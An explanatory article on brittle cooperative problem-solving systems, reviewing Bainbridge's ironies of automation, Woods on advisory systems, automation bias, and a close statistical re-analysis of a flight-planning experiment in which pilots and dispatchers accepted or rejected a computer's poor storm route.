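# Brittleness in cooperative problem-solving systems: how a computer's failures degrade the work of the people who use it

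## What is a brittle cooperative problem-solving system?

In a cooperative problem-solving system, a person and a computer aid work on a problem together, and the person makes the final decision. Examples include a physician consulting a diagnostic program before prescribing and an airline dispatcher planning a flight with a tool that proposes routes. These aids tend to be brittle, meaning they perform well in the situations their designers foresaw but poorly in others, often without warning. The harm this causes depends largely on the person, who may catch the computer's bad answer or may do worse than if it had offered none.

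### Expert systems and optimisation tools

Much of the early research concerned expert systems. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) uses the term for computer programs that apply substantial knowledge of a specific area to problem solving. Usually, a programmer interviews a specialist and writes down what the specialist knows as if-then rules, such as "if the motor hums but does not turn, and the supply voltage is normal, suspect the starting capacitor." The user types in observations, and the program applies the rules that fit, using the conclusions of some as conditions for others, until it produces a diagnosis, often with a confidence rating. Employers had a practical reason to want such programs. According to *Machine Intelligence for ATE*, an article on automatic test equipment, maintenance technicians had to look after more equipment of more kinds over larger territories,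 while experts retired and fewer, less well trained people replaced them. A program that held the retired expert's knowledge would fill the gap, but the less well trained successor would be the only person on hand to notice when the program was wrong.

An optimisation tool doesn't need rules from a specialist. Its designer defines a set X of permitted plans and a function f that scores each plan by the money, fuel or minutes it uses, and the program searches X for the plan x with the lowest f(x). For a delivery firm, X might hold every order in which a van could visit forty addresses, far more than a person could compare. The program's answer is the best plan only among those in X and only as measured by f. If the designer leaves something out of f, the search tends to favour plans that score well because of the omission. For example, a planner that ignores tolls will send vans down toll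 roads whenever those roads are a minute faster.

### What "cooperative" meant

In a cooperative system, the computer contributes to a decision that a person makes, whereas an automated system carries out its own decisions under human supervision. Researchers in the 1980s and early 1990s had quite different ideas about how much the computer should contribute and in what form.

For *Beyond Intelligent Interfaces* (1992), Fischer and Reeves recorded conversations between customers and sales staff at McGuckin Hardware in Boulder, Colorado, a shop with more than 350,000 different items. They wanted a working example of joint problem solving on which to model computers. One customer asked for a couple of heaters for a downstairs hallway. After the two had agreed on the heaters, the customer mentioned that the hallway got so cold because of the stairs at the end of it. The salesperson asked where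 the stairs led, then suggested a door across them or a ceiling fan to blow the warm air back down. The problem had changed from heating the hallway to keeping the heat there. Neither of them could have made that change alone, because customers usually understood the problem better and the staff understood the possible solutions better. Misunderstandings were common in these conversations, but a few more questions almost always resolved them. Fischer and Reeves picked the shop for its success, so their study shows what good cooperation looks like but provides little evidence of how often computers achieve it.

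Many expert systems were built on a much narrower idea of cooperation. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), David Woods, then at the Westinghouse research centre in Pittsburgh, illustrated it with an imaginary "computer consultant". The user starts a session, the machine requests data, the user supplies them, the machine offers a solution, perhaps with an explanation, and the user accepts or overrides it. The user's two jobs are to supply data and filter out bad solutions. Woods left readers to judge how many real products fitted the description, though he noted considerable commercial pressure to build them that way.

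Woods also objected to developers judging such machines by whether their solutions were usually correct. He wanted them to judge joint performance, the quality of the outcome that the person and the machine reach together. He cited mathematical analyses in which a person making decisions based on an automatic detector's output could do significantly better or significantly worse than the detector alone, depending on how readily the detector raised an alarm and how busy the person was. His standard was that the pair should do better than either could alone. Applying it requires knowing the unaided baseline, which is how well the same kind of person does the same task without the system's advice. A program that is right 90% of the time may still make results worse if its users were right 95% of the time without it and now defer to it.

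### Where brittleness comes from

A system's competence envelope is the range of situations in which its model and methods give sound results. The system may outperform any human within that range, but just outside it, its answers can be badly wrong while the screen looks the same.

*Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) traces how designers come to build brittle systems. It treats brittleness as one of the critical problems in designing advanced decision aids and names four sources. An imaginary program that plans routes for lorries can illustrate all four.

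The designer may fail to anticipate a scenario. Suppose a marathon closes half the city centre on a Sunday morning, but the program cannot represent a road that is open on Saturday and closed the next day. It then plans Sunday's route along the closed roads.

The designer may also simplify on purpose, because of cost, time or the limits of the technology. The lorry program's designer knew that traffic varies by the hour, but hourly data were expensive, so each road got a single average speed. As a result, the program's routes are good at eleven in the morning but very poor at half past five.

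Smith and colleagues also list a subtler source of brittleness, which is a designer's failure to predict how the system will behave in certain situations. For example, a designer might set the program to minimise the number of late deliveries, expecting this to keep every customer roughly on time. Then a lorry breaks down and one delivery has to be late. The code runs exactly as written, but it counts a delivery six hours late the same as one ten minutes late, so the program moves that customer to the very end of the day if this helps anyone else at all.

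Finally, programmers can implement a sound design incorrectly. For example, if a county supplies its bridge heights in feet and the program reads them as metres, a bridge of 13 feet (just under 4 metres) appears high enough for any lorry.

These causes call for different repairs. A designer who simplified on purpose knows where the weak spot is and could print a warning next to every route planned for the rush hour. Ordinary testing has a fair chance of exposing the bridge error, since a tester can compare the program with its specification. But nobody can write a test for the marathon without first thinking of marathons. In all four cases, the driver sees a tidy route on the screen, with nothing to distinguish it from a good one.

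### The person as a safety valve

The typical remedy, which Smith and colleagues describe as a "safety valve", is to keep a person in the loop. The computer recommends a solution, and the person uses their own expertise to make the final decision.

A person who checks a computer's recommendations can catch many of the poor ones. Let m be the probability that a recommendation is poor, and h the probability that the person accepts it when it is poor. The probability that a poor recommendation is made and accepted is then m × h. Suppose the computer errs in 5 per cent of cases, and the person, judging alone, would make the same mistake in 10 per cent of those. The product is 0.5 per cent, a tenth of the computer's own error rate. But this result holds only if seeing the recommendation does not change h. If seeing it raises h to 60 per cent, the product is 3 per cent, and more than half of the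 protection is lost.

This safeguard assumes that the person's judgement stays independent of the machine's. The assumption can fail even if the machine has no psychological effect on the person, because cases outside its competence envelope are often unusual, and unusual cases are hard for people too. Both are therefore likely to make mistakes on the same cases. More worryingly, the recommendation may change how the person thinks about the problem, as Smith, McCoy and Layton found when they gave pilots and dispatchers a flight-planning tool. Well before that experiment, people who studied factories had given some of the best reasons to doubt the safeguard.

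### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, where automatic controllers run the process and a human operator stands by in case something goes wrong. She argued that designers see the operator as unreliable and inefficient and would like to eliminate the role, but that designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. Designers also leave the operator with whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks form an arbitrary collection that includes the hard ones, and the operator often gets little support for doing them.

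One of the tasks left to the operator is taking over when the automatic control fails. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Skills of this kind fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may have become a beginner again. Yet taking over needs more skill than usual, because something is probably wrong with the plant.

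Knowledge fades in much the same way, because people best recall what they use often. They also learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Operators also work from a running picture of what the plant is doing. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture, but someone who has to step in within seconds has to act without it.

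The other task left to the operator is monitoring. Bainbridge cited laboratory vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could effectively watch a display for no more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Alarms can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Managers sometimes make operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

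Bainbridge's deepest objection is that the human monitor has an impossible task, even if they never tire. A computer can make a fully specified decision faster than a person can, weighing more factors against more exact criteria, so no one can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the plant's owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job, it is hard to see why anyone should trust that same judgement when it disagrees with the computer.

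Her proposed remedies include giving operators practice, through a short period of manual control in every shift or time on a simulator. She also argued that automatic systems should fail obviously rather than get worse gradually, as people do, because a gradual decline is difficult to spot. If a person must check the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should reach them by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if this makes it less technically efficient. The most successful systems, which rarely need a human to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

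*Ironies of Automation* is five pages long and consists mostly of reasoning, supported by other people's experiments and the occasional story from a plant. It does not measure how often operators fail or claim that automation makes things worse overall. Bainbridge cited a study in which people controlled a single simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Not all of the paper's reasoning applies to computers that advise people rather than control a process. A dispatcher who receives a recommendation has to decide something every time, so the half-hour limit on vigilance hardly applies. The loss of skill does apply, as does the question of whose judgement should prevail. Bainbridge remarked that operators who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than those who work out the actions themselves, and get no practice in thinking. Nearly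 thirty years later, *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three fields to identify where the ironies persist.

### The same doubt about advice

Woods extended these worries to machines that only advise. His hypothetical consultant leaves the user responsible for the outcome and, in theory, free to override its advice. But he argued that a user who can only accept or reject the advice can fall into a double bind. Some users will reject everything and find reasons to call the machine unreliable. Others will never override it, because the consequences of going against the computer's advice and being wrong are too serious. Other researchers had observed this bind with conventional decision aids that offered solutions.

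Woods wrote in 1985 that very little was known about whether people can tell good machine answers from bad ones. He suggested treating the task as signal detection, which separates a checker's sensitivity from their response criterion. Sensitivity is the ability to tell a correct solution from an incorrect one, and the response criterion is how much evidence the checker wants before accepting a solution. Telling users to be more careful has limited value because a stricter criterion makes them reject more good answers as well as more bad ones. To sort answers better, they need greater sensitivity, which depends on expertise that they may be losing for the reasons Bainbridge gave.

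The confidence figures that many of these programs displayed did not make the sorting easier. Woods noted that the methods behind the figures often supported only a ranking, while the display presented them as measurements. A reader who sees 0.8 beside one diagnosis and 0.4 beside another will naturally take the first to be twice as likely, though the calculation may not justify that.

Users can protect their independence by solving the problem themselves first and then comparing their answer with the computer's. Woods thought this plausible but wasteful, because the person and the machine do the same job when each could have contributed what the other lacked. It also takes time. Bainbridge had mentioned a study in which the whole system performed worse with computer aid than without it, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer was extra work.

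The alternative, taking over only where the machine cannot finish, can be just as much work. Woods quoted a complaint from chip design, where a layout program places the components of a circuit and draws the connections. If the program leaves five wires unconnected, the engineer is supposed to fix them, but does not know why it put anything where it did and has to think through the whole problem from the beginning.

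Woods expected that this kind of pairing would probably do no better than the machine alone and might do worse, but his argument was about a hypothetical system. In *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) observed technicians using a real expert system to diagnose faults, the kind of work for which employers had originally wanted such programs.

### Automation bias and overreliance

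Automation bias is the tendency to use a computer's output in place of one's own search for and weighing of information. As long as the computer is right, this may do no harm and save a good deal of time. Overreliance means following a system in cases where the person would have done better without it, so the term describes a result rather than a way of working. The lorry driver who never looks at a map shows automation bias all year, but overrelies on the system only on the morning of the marathon, when following it leads to a worse outcome.

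Because of this difference, an experiment needs both misleading cases, where the system's advice is wrong or poor, and an unaided baseline for the same cases. Overreliance can only show up in misleading cases, and a trial of typical cases may contain hardly any. Without the baseline, even a trial full of misleading cases proves little. Suppose 40 per cent of dispatchers choose a bad route after the computer suggests it. If 40 per cent of similar dispatchers choose that route without the suggestion, the case was hard and the computer did no damage. If only 10 per cent do, the suggestion probably caused the higher rate.

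## What did pilots and dispatchers do with a poor computer-suggested route?

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, reported an experiment in which thirty airline pilots each replanned four flights around storms. Ten pilots had to draw their own routes, ten could ask a computer for one, and ten were shown a computer's suggestion from the start. The suggestion was poor in one of the four cases. Four of the ten pilots who were shown it from the start chose that route, compared with one of the ten who drew their own.

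Those numbers are small and do not by themselves show that the suggestion did harm. The experiment gives much firmer evidence that suggestions change which route pilots choose, but that evidence comes from a case where the suggested route was reasonable.

### Replanning a flight

An airliner's flight plan sets out its route, altitudes and speeds, but the crew rarely follow it exactly. Storms move, controllers hold the aircraft at a lower altitude, a runway closes or a passenger falls ill. Pilots, air traffic controllers and the airline's dispatchers, who plan flights and follow them from the ground, then have to work out a change. Airliners over the United States often flew along jet routes, fixed airways linking named points called navigational fixes, so changing the route mostly meant choosing a different sequence of fixes from a great many possibilities. The planner had to avoid dangerous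 weather while also considering fuel, arrival time and the passengers' comfort.

The experimenters built a simulator called the Flight-Planning Test Bed for this one task. They had first studied five airline crews in a flight simulator, according to *Graphical Interfaces for Cooperative Planning Systems* (Smith, Layton and McCoy). The thirty pilots used a version that ran on a Macintosh with two colour screens. The left screen showed a map of the United States with the aircraft, its route and whatever weather the pilot chose to display, such as radar images, fronts or winds. The pilot could switch between the current weather and a forecast for one hour ahead. The right screen listed the legs of a route with their altitudes and expected turbulence. Below that list, the pilot could compare up to four routes by arrival time, distance and fuel left on landing. Smith and McCoy (1991) explained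 in *Enroute Flight Planning* that they had matched the fuel consumption and speeds to those of a Boeing 757 so that the figures would fit what pilots expected.

The experiment compared three versions of this tool. In the sketching-only version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on one fix after another, and the computer filled in recommended altitudes, arrival times and remaining fuel but never proposed a route.

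The on-request version kept the sketching tool. The pilot could also set a destination and the most turbulence and precipitation he would accept, then ask for the shortest route within those limits. If he didn't like the route, he could change the limits and ask again, or sketch one himself.

The automatic version had both tools and also displayed a computed route as soon as the case began. For that first suggestion, it used the strictest possible limits: no turbulence, no precipitation and no change of destination. The experimenters told these pilots they could accept the suggestion, keep the original route or develop their own.

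All thirty pilots had the same maps, weather data and fuel calculations from the computer. The experiment varied whether they also got advice about where to fly. The sketchers got no such advice, so their choices can serve as the baseline for judging its effect.

The pilots were all male volunteers from eight major airlines, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying and 1,800 hours in military aircraft. The experimenters randomly assigned them to the three versions. Each session lasted about three hours, and roughly half of that was training. The pilots then worked through the same four cases in the same order, thinking aloud. Afterwards, the experimenters asked each pilot to assess all the possible routes for every case, including those he had not tried. They found no apparent link between a pilot's performance and his flying experience or familiarity with computers.

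### What the pilots chose

The table gives the number of pilots, out of ten in each group, who made a particular choice. The last column counts those who worked out detailed routes in more than one direction, such as both north and south of a storm. Its three numbers are for the sketching-only, on-request and automatic groups, in that order.

| Case | Choice counted | Sketching only | On request | Automatic | Worked out more than one direction |
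|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to Northbrook | Computer's northern route | 2 | 9 | 9 | 4, 0, 0 |
| 2. Oakland to Joliet | North, the quicker way | 6 | 9 | 10 | 8, 5, 4 |
| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | Poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5, 3, 9 |
| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | North, as the computer suggested | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6, 5, 9 |

In Case 1, a solid line of thunderstorms lay across the route from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago. The storms reached 37,000 feet and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000, so it had to go round. All thirty pilots went north. The computer's route turned towards the destination early and passed fairly close to the forecast storms, and eighteen of the twenty pilots who could get a computed route took it. Only two of the ten sketchers chose that path, while six stayed farther north to give the storms more room. Layton and colleagues calculated a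 probability of less than 0.4% that chance alone would make the three groups differ this much. They considered all these routes reasonable, so the computer's influence did no harm in this case. It even helped some pilots save fuel, because the computer's route left the original one at an efficient point, whereas two of the sketchers turned off too late and wasted fuel.

Case 2 was a flight from Oakland to Joliet, again with a line of storms in the way. Northern routes had tailwinds and southern routes had headwinds, but the storm at the southern end looked smaller, which made going south tempting. Four of the ten sketchers chose southern routes, which burned about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer than the northern ones. Three of the sketchers had never opened the wind display.

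The pilots in the on-request group looked at the winds even less. Seven of the ten never opened the display, yet nine of the ten went north, as the computer's route did. Some of them apparently relied on the computer's answer instead of checking the data themselves. This would be a harmless case of automation bias.

In Case 4, a single storm stood near Dallas on the way from Albuquerque to New Orleans. The computer suggested going north of it, which saved about three minutes and 368 pounds of fuel, roughly 2%. However, the storm was drifting north-east, and pilots have a rule of thumb to pass thunderstorms on the upwind side. Seven pilots in the automatic group took the northern route, compared with five in each of the other groups, a difference that could easily be chance. One pilot in each group stayed on the original path and flew over the storm.

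Case 4 had no right answer, and pilots disagreed about it whichever version they used. Smith and McCoy quote one pilot on the trade-off: "It's 3 minutes longer to the south, but that stuff's moving to the north." Ten of the thirty thought it was worth burning extra fuel to keep away from the storm. A computer that always minimises distance within fixed limits will suit only some of these pilots, even when it works as designed.

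### Why the computer's route was poor in Case 3

Case 3 involved a summer flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio that had taken off two minutes earlier. The storms were scattered over a large area instead of forming a line. Their tops ranged from 28,000 to 43,000 feet, and one of the tallest storms was directly on the planned path. The pilot could go around to the west or the east, but both routes had problems.

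The computer's eastern route ran between two large, severe thunderstorms and passed extremely close to where an intense one was forecast. Summer storms in Texas are known for changing quickly. The two storms could have grown and joined, closing the gap just as the aircraft arrived.

The program proposed this route because it treated the forecast as certain. In simplified form, its method is to reject any route with a point where the forecast weather, when the plane would be there, is more severe than the pilot will accept, and then pick the shortest remaining route. It doesn't consider how likely the actual weather is to exceed the pilot's limit, so a route that clears a forecast storm by five miles passes the test just as well as one that clears it by a hundred. The wider detour is usually longer, so the program tends to choose the route closer to the storm.

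In Case 1, the computer also routed the plane closer to the storms than most of the sketchers did, but its route was still acceptable. In Case 3, the same method produced a route that the experimenters called very poor.

The route also depended on the pilot's settings. The computer returned the riskier eastern route if he asked for no forecast turbulence or precipitation, but a better, western route if he allowed light turbulence and light precipitation. The automatic version always started with the stricter setting, so it showed the eastern route to all ten of its users.

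This was a known simplification. Smith and McCoy had written in 1991 that a designer may not know how to make a computer reason about uncertain forecasts. The experimenters chose Case 3 to expose this weakness and used real weather data from the National Center for Atmospheric Research. They expected some pilots in the automatic group to accept the eastern route because the computer had recommended it.

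Four pilots in the automatic group chose the poor route, as did three in the on-request group and one sketcher. The experimenters considered this a bad decision, and some of those who made it later agreed. Smith and McCoy wrote in their 1991 report that the four pilots in the automatic group concluded during the debriefing that they had chosen a very poor option. The sketcher also said afterwards that the western route was clearly preferable.

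The pilots worked as a safety valve some of the time. A fully automatic planner with the same settings would have sent every flight between the storms, but six of the ten pilots who saw that suggestion rejected it. If we take the counts at face value, though, pilots who didn't see the suggestion avoided that route nine times in ten, so seeing it raised the chance of ending up on the computer's bad route (h in the safety-valve calculation) from 10% to 40%.

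The four pilots did not simply press a button to accept the route. In Case 3, nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out detailed routes in more than one direction, more than in either other group, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant. Recordings of pilots thinking aloud suggest that the way they compared these routes led some of them to accept the poor one.

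### What the aid did well

In Cases 1, 2 and 4, every pilot chose an acceptable plan, whichever version he used. The computed routes also spared pilots a difficult search. In Case 3, two of the sketchers each made six attempts before settling on a route. Another went east around the entire storm system and used 24% more fuel than the more reasonable western route would have. He was one of the nine sketchers who avoided the computer's eastern route, so those nine should not all count as successes.

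The pilots liked the tool. One wished his airline had it in its operations department and added, "You'd have to kill guys to get them off of it." Pilots this enthusiastic would probably use the tool if they had it, but their enthusiasm doesn't indicate whether they would catch a poor suggestion.

Drawing routes by hand did not guarantee a sound decision either. The sketcher who chose the eastern route in Case 3 had no computer suggestion, but picked each fix in turn and never compared the whole route with a western one. Layton and colleagues concluded that it is too simple to tell designers to avoid automation so that people stay involved. People who are fully involved also make mistakes, some of which a computer would have prevented.

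How to weigh these risks and benefits depends heavily on how often cases like the flight to San Antonio come up. Suppose that one flight in a hundred resembles Case 3 and the rest resemble Case 2. If the pilots' choices in the experiment are representative, an airline that moves from sketching to automatic suggestions saves about 1.2% of its fuel on ordinary flights, since four in ten sketchers would otherwise burn 3% more. It also sends three more flights in every thousand along a route like the eastern one. An evaluation of fifty flights would probably show the fuel saving but include no dangerous flights like Case 3. The airline would conclude that the tool was an improvement, which would be true for those fifty flights.

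### How much thirty pilots can show

The comparison of four pilots with one is the experiment's most direct evidence of overreliance. Layton and colleagues reported no significance test for it, although they tested several of their other results. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split this uneven if the version of the tool made no difference. Of the twenty pilots in the sketching-only and automatic groups, five chose the eastern route. There are 15,504 ways to pick five people out of twenty, and in 4,704 of them, four or all five come from the same group. The probability is therefore about 30%, and researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they call a result significant.

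The experimenters had predicted the direction of the effect, so one could argue for counting only splits in that direction. That lowers the figure to 15%, which is still weak evidence. A chi-square test comparing all three groups at once (1, 3 and 4 out of 10) also gives about 30%.

The suggestion may still have had an effect, but an experiment with ten pilots in each group had little chance of detecting one. Even if the true rates were 10% and 40%, an experiment of this size would give a significant result only about 15 times in 100. The experimenters would have needed more than thirty pilots in each group to have a good chance of finding such a difference. The individual rates are also very uncertain. A count of four in ten is compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%, and one in ten with a rate from under 1% to about 45%.

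*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer account of the same experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, states that one design "caused four times as many pilots" to accept a poor change of route. The ratio is correct, but it compares four people with one. If one more sketcher had gone east, the ratio would have been two to one.

Case 1 provides better evidence that the suggestions influenced pilots. Two of ten sketchers took the computer's route, compared with nine of ten in the automatic group. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 0.5% of the time (Fisher's test), and the result would remain significant after correcting for the four cases examined.

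This finding calls for caution for two reasons. The experimenters had expected in general that people with automatic suggestions would think less about uncertain forecasts, but they had not predicted that this would show up in Case 1. Also, a sketcher choosing among hundreds of similar paths will seldom draw exactly the one a computer would pick, so some disagreement was inevitable. But such disagreement should scatter the routes on both sides of the computer's, and six of the ten sketchers went farther from the storms. Those six talked about the possibility that the forecast was wrong.

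Together, these two cases make overreliance plausible. In Case 1, pilots with a computed route mostly followed it, even though it took them closer to the storms than most of those who sketched their own wanted to go. The same tendency may have led some pilots in Case 3 to accept the eastern route. The counts in that case fit this explanation, but the inference is uncertain.

The evidence that the suggestions helped in Case 2 also comes from a small sample. Layton and colleagues found a significant difference among the three groups (p just under 0.044), but their chi-square test is unreliable when so few people are expected to make one of the choices. Fisher's test comparing only the sketchers with the automatic group gives p of about 0.09. The small sample is therefore nearly as strong a reason to doubt the fuel saved in Case 2 as the harm in Case 3.

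The order of the cases is another problem. Every pilot worked on the San Antonio flight third, after two flights on which the computer's routes had been good. Pilots in the automatic group had just seen it make two good suggestions, which may have made them readier to accept the next one. The order is realistic, since real users would normally have seen good suggestions for much longer, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of seeing a suggestion from the effect of having recently seen good ones.

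The pilots were also working in a simulator rather than flying. *An empirical evaluation of computer-based tools to aid in enroute flight planning* (Layton, Smith and colleagues, 1992) describes the test bed as a part-task simulation, meaning that it reproduces one part of a job. Each pilot worked alone, with no co-pilot or dispatcher to object to his plan and no passengers on board, and had used the tool for about an hour and a half. A crew in the air could look at the sky ahead and revise a route an hour later, and one pilot in Case 3 chose a western route on the understanding that he might have to modify it. These differences could make the experiment's estimate of the harm too high or too low. A second person might catch the mistake, but a tired crew with other work to do might check less carefully than a volunteer who knows that researchers are recording him.

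### The dispatchers

Dispatchers plan routes for a living, so a poor suggestion might mislead them less often than it misleads pilots. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) reports the same experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. The researchers wanted to know when the computer's suggestions influence dispatchers' planning, for better or worse, and how those suggestions change their thinking.

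In 1997, Smith and colleagues brought together the two studies, which had 57 participants in total. They concluded that a suggestion which appears early, while someone is still working on the problem, can significantly affect how that person assesses the situation and evaluates the alternatives. They wrote that a poor suggestion at that stage can strongly influence the person to make a poor decision.

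Their summary of the combined results states that conclusion without giving a count for each version of the tool, but we can work out roughly which choices by the dispatchers would support it. Suppose nine dispatchers used each version and chose the eastern route about as often as the pilots did, which would mean one in the sketching-only group and four in the automatic group. The combined counts would then be 2 of 19 and 8 of 19, and Fisher's test would give a probability of about 6%. That would move the evidence from weak to borderline, and a somewhat larger effect among the dispatchers would make it significant by the usual standard.

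The second study also matters because its results, unlike the first study's, can't be attributed to inexperience at planning. Pilots usually receive their routes from someone else, but dispatchers plan routes every day. The 1997 conclusion therefore applies to people using a planning tool for their regular work.

The emphasis on *early* suggestions is harder to reconcile with the pilots' results. If timing were what mattered, the automatic version should have misled many more pilots than the on-request version, which showed a computed route only when asked. In the 1994 paper, the automatic version misled four pilots and the on-request version misled three, which is practically no difference. Given those figures, the availability of a computed route might mislead people regardless of when it appears.

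An earlier count gives a different impression. In December 1991, before the last pilots had taken part, Smith and McCoy reported that four of ten pilots in the automatic group, one of seven sketchers and none of the nine pilots in the on-request group had made the poor choice. The difference between the automatic and on-request groups suggests that timing matters, although Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 9%. The 1994 table counts three pilots in the on-request group, but only one more pilot had joined that group since the 1991 report, so the experimenters may have changed what they counted. The 1991 report describes a choice that pilots judged to be very poor in the debriefing, whereas the 1994 table includes everyone who selected the computer's eastern route. If that explains the discrepancy, at least two pilots in the on-request group chose the eastern route and did not regard it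 as very poor afterwards.

The two versions also differed in more than timing. The automatic version always began with the strict limits that produced the eastern route, but a pilot in the on-request group who allowed light turbulence and light precipitation got the western route first. A fair test of timing would show both groups the same poor route, one group at the start and the other after its pilots had studied the weather themselves.

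Studying dispatchers as well as pilots gives a better estimate of how people respond to this particular mistake, but it doesn't show how they respond to others. All 57 people faced the same storms on the way to San Antonio and the same eastern route between them. That route looked good on the forecast map, but a person could recognise its flaw by thinking about how storms behave. People might catch a more obvious error far more often and a less obvious one hardly ever.

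## Why do experts accept a poor suggestion after checking it?

Four of the ten pilots in the automatic group chose the poor eastern route to San Antonio. Nine of the ten had worked out detailed routes in more than one direction, so at least three of the four chose the eastern route over an alternative they had worked out.

Layton and colleagues also recorded which displays each pilot opened. The table gives the counts for Case 3, out of ten pilots in each group.

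| In Case 3, pilots who... | Sketching only | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked out more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Opened the radar display | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Opened the display of fronts | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Opened the wind display | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Displayed the jet routes | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Took the computer's eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The automatic group looked at about as much information as the sketchers did. The on-request group looked at the least but made the poor choice no more often than the automatic group, so searching more was not associated with choosing better.

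The figure of nine probably overstates how much the automatic group explored. Those pilots started with the computer's eastern route already on the screen, so a single western sketch gave them two directions, while a pilot in the sketching group had to draw both. The gap between nine and five could also be chance, since Fisher's test gives a probability of about 14%. Even so, these numbers give little support to the idea that the automatic suggestion made pilots stop looking.

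It did seem to have that effect in Case 1, the flight from Portland, where none of the twenty pilots who could get a computed route worked out more than one direction. In the later cases, four, nine and then nine pilots in the automatic group did so. The later weather may have looked more worrying, or the pilots may have become more comfortable with the tool. Everyone flew the cases in the same order, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

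### Drawing a route one leg at a time

In Case 1, most sketchers stayed farther from the storms than the computer's route did. Layton and colleagues traced this difference to one decision at the navigational fix DPR. From there, a pilot passing north of the storms could continue to a fix well clear of them or start turning south towards his destination on a leg close to the forecast storms.

A sketcher had to choose the next fix himself, so he zoomed in on the area around DPR, where he could see both the shorter leg and the edge of the forecast storm. Several sketchers then wondered about the forecast. One considered what would happen "if the system moved further north and the thunderstorms started to pop up". They chose the leg that stayed north.

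Eighteen of the other twenty pilots looked at the computer's finished route on the map of the whole country and decided it was fine. One pilot in the on-request group asked for a route, read off the time and fuel, and selected it because it was shorter and left him plenty of fuel on arrival. In the recording, he doesn't mention that the storm might move. He presumably knew as much about thunderstorms as the sketchers did, but he did not have to choose a leg at DPR, so he had no reason to study the map there.

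The experimenters admit in the paper that they unintentionally behaved like the pilots in the automatic group. They had chosen Case 1 themselves but hadn't foreseen the sketchers' wider detours.

This explanation is plausible, but it relies heavily on what pilots said aloud. Drawing a route takes longer than approving one and involves more decisions, so sketchers had more chances to mention the forecast. A pilot who didn't mention it may still have thought about it. The routes weaken this objection, because the sketchers who talked about the storm moving also flew farther from it.

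Nine of the ten on-request pilots displayed the jet routes in Case 1, almost as many as the sketchers, yet nine of the ten still took the computer's route. Having the fixes on the map was evidently not enough. If Layton and colleagues are right, zooming in to choose a leg made the difference, but they didn't report how many pilots in each group zoomed in. A direct test would be to show pilots the computer's route in close-up, one leg at a time, and ask them to approve each leg. If they then moved away from the storms as the sketchers did, the close view would be the likely cause.

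Close views can also mislead. The one sketcher who took the eastern route in Case 3 had zoomed in on the area around Denver, where he saw moderate storms just south of Pueblo, Colorado. He turned east to avoid them and ended up between the two severe storms. He had also been looking at the forecast for an hour ahead instead of the current weather map, which he needed for the start of the flight and which showed no storms south of Pueblo.

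Zooming in appears to have led to a cautious route in Case 1 and a dangerous one in Case 3. An explanation that fits both outcomes after the fact has little value until someone uses it to predict which will happen in a new case. Layton and colleagues wanted designers to make such predictions by writing out, for each scenario, what users would probably look at and think.

### Ruling out a route for one fault

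The recording of pilot A9 shows how someone could check the computer's suggestion in Case 3 and still accept it. He compared the suggested eastern route with the original one before looking at any weather. Then he studied the weather and sketched a western route. The forecast showed moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet over the last third of that route, so he rejected it and took the eastern one. In the debriefing, he said he would prefer the western route.

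Several other pilots in his group did much the same. They noted the computer's route, worked out a western one and rejected it because of the turbulence. Seeing no other plausible option, they went back to the computer's route. They showed no sign of having considered how uncertain the weather around it was.

Layton and colleagues identified this as elimination by aspects, a strategy the psychologist Amos Tversky described in 1972. A person using it picks one criterion, discards every option that fails it, and repeats this with further criteria until one option is left. Someone looking for a flat might discard everything above £1,000 a month, then everything without a garden. This is much easier than weighing rent against gardens and commuting time for thirty flats, but it rules out a flat at £1,005 in the first round even if that flat is better in every other way.

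With only two options, a single criterion can decide the choice, and the person never has to examine the option that remains. In Tversky's model, the person picks the criterion at random, but is more likely to pick an important one. Suppose the eastern route's only advantage is a smooth forecast, to which a pilot gives weight s, and the western route's only advantage is that it doesn't run between two severe storms, to which he gives weight c. Under the model, he goes west with probability c/(c + s). A pilot who cares four times as much about the storms as about turbulence goes west 80% of the time. But if it doesn't occur to him that the storms could grow, c is effectively zero and he always goes east, even if he would have cared a great deal had he thought of it.

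Layton and colleagues did not fit this formula to their pilots, but the formula shows why a careful check may achieve so little. The program had searched for a route with no forecast turbulence, so a pilot who checked the eastern route for it was repeating one of the program's own tests, which the route was almost certain to pass. To find the route's flaw, he had to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong, a question the program's designers had left out.

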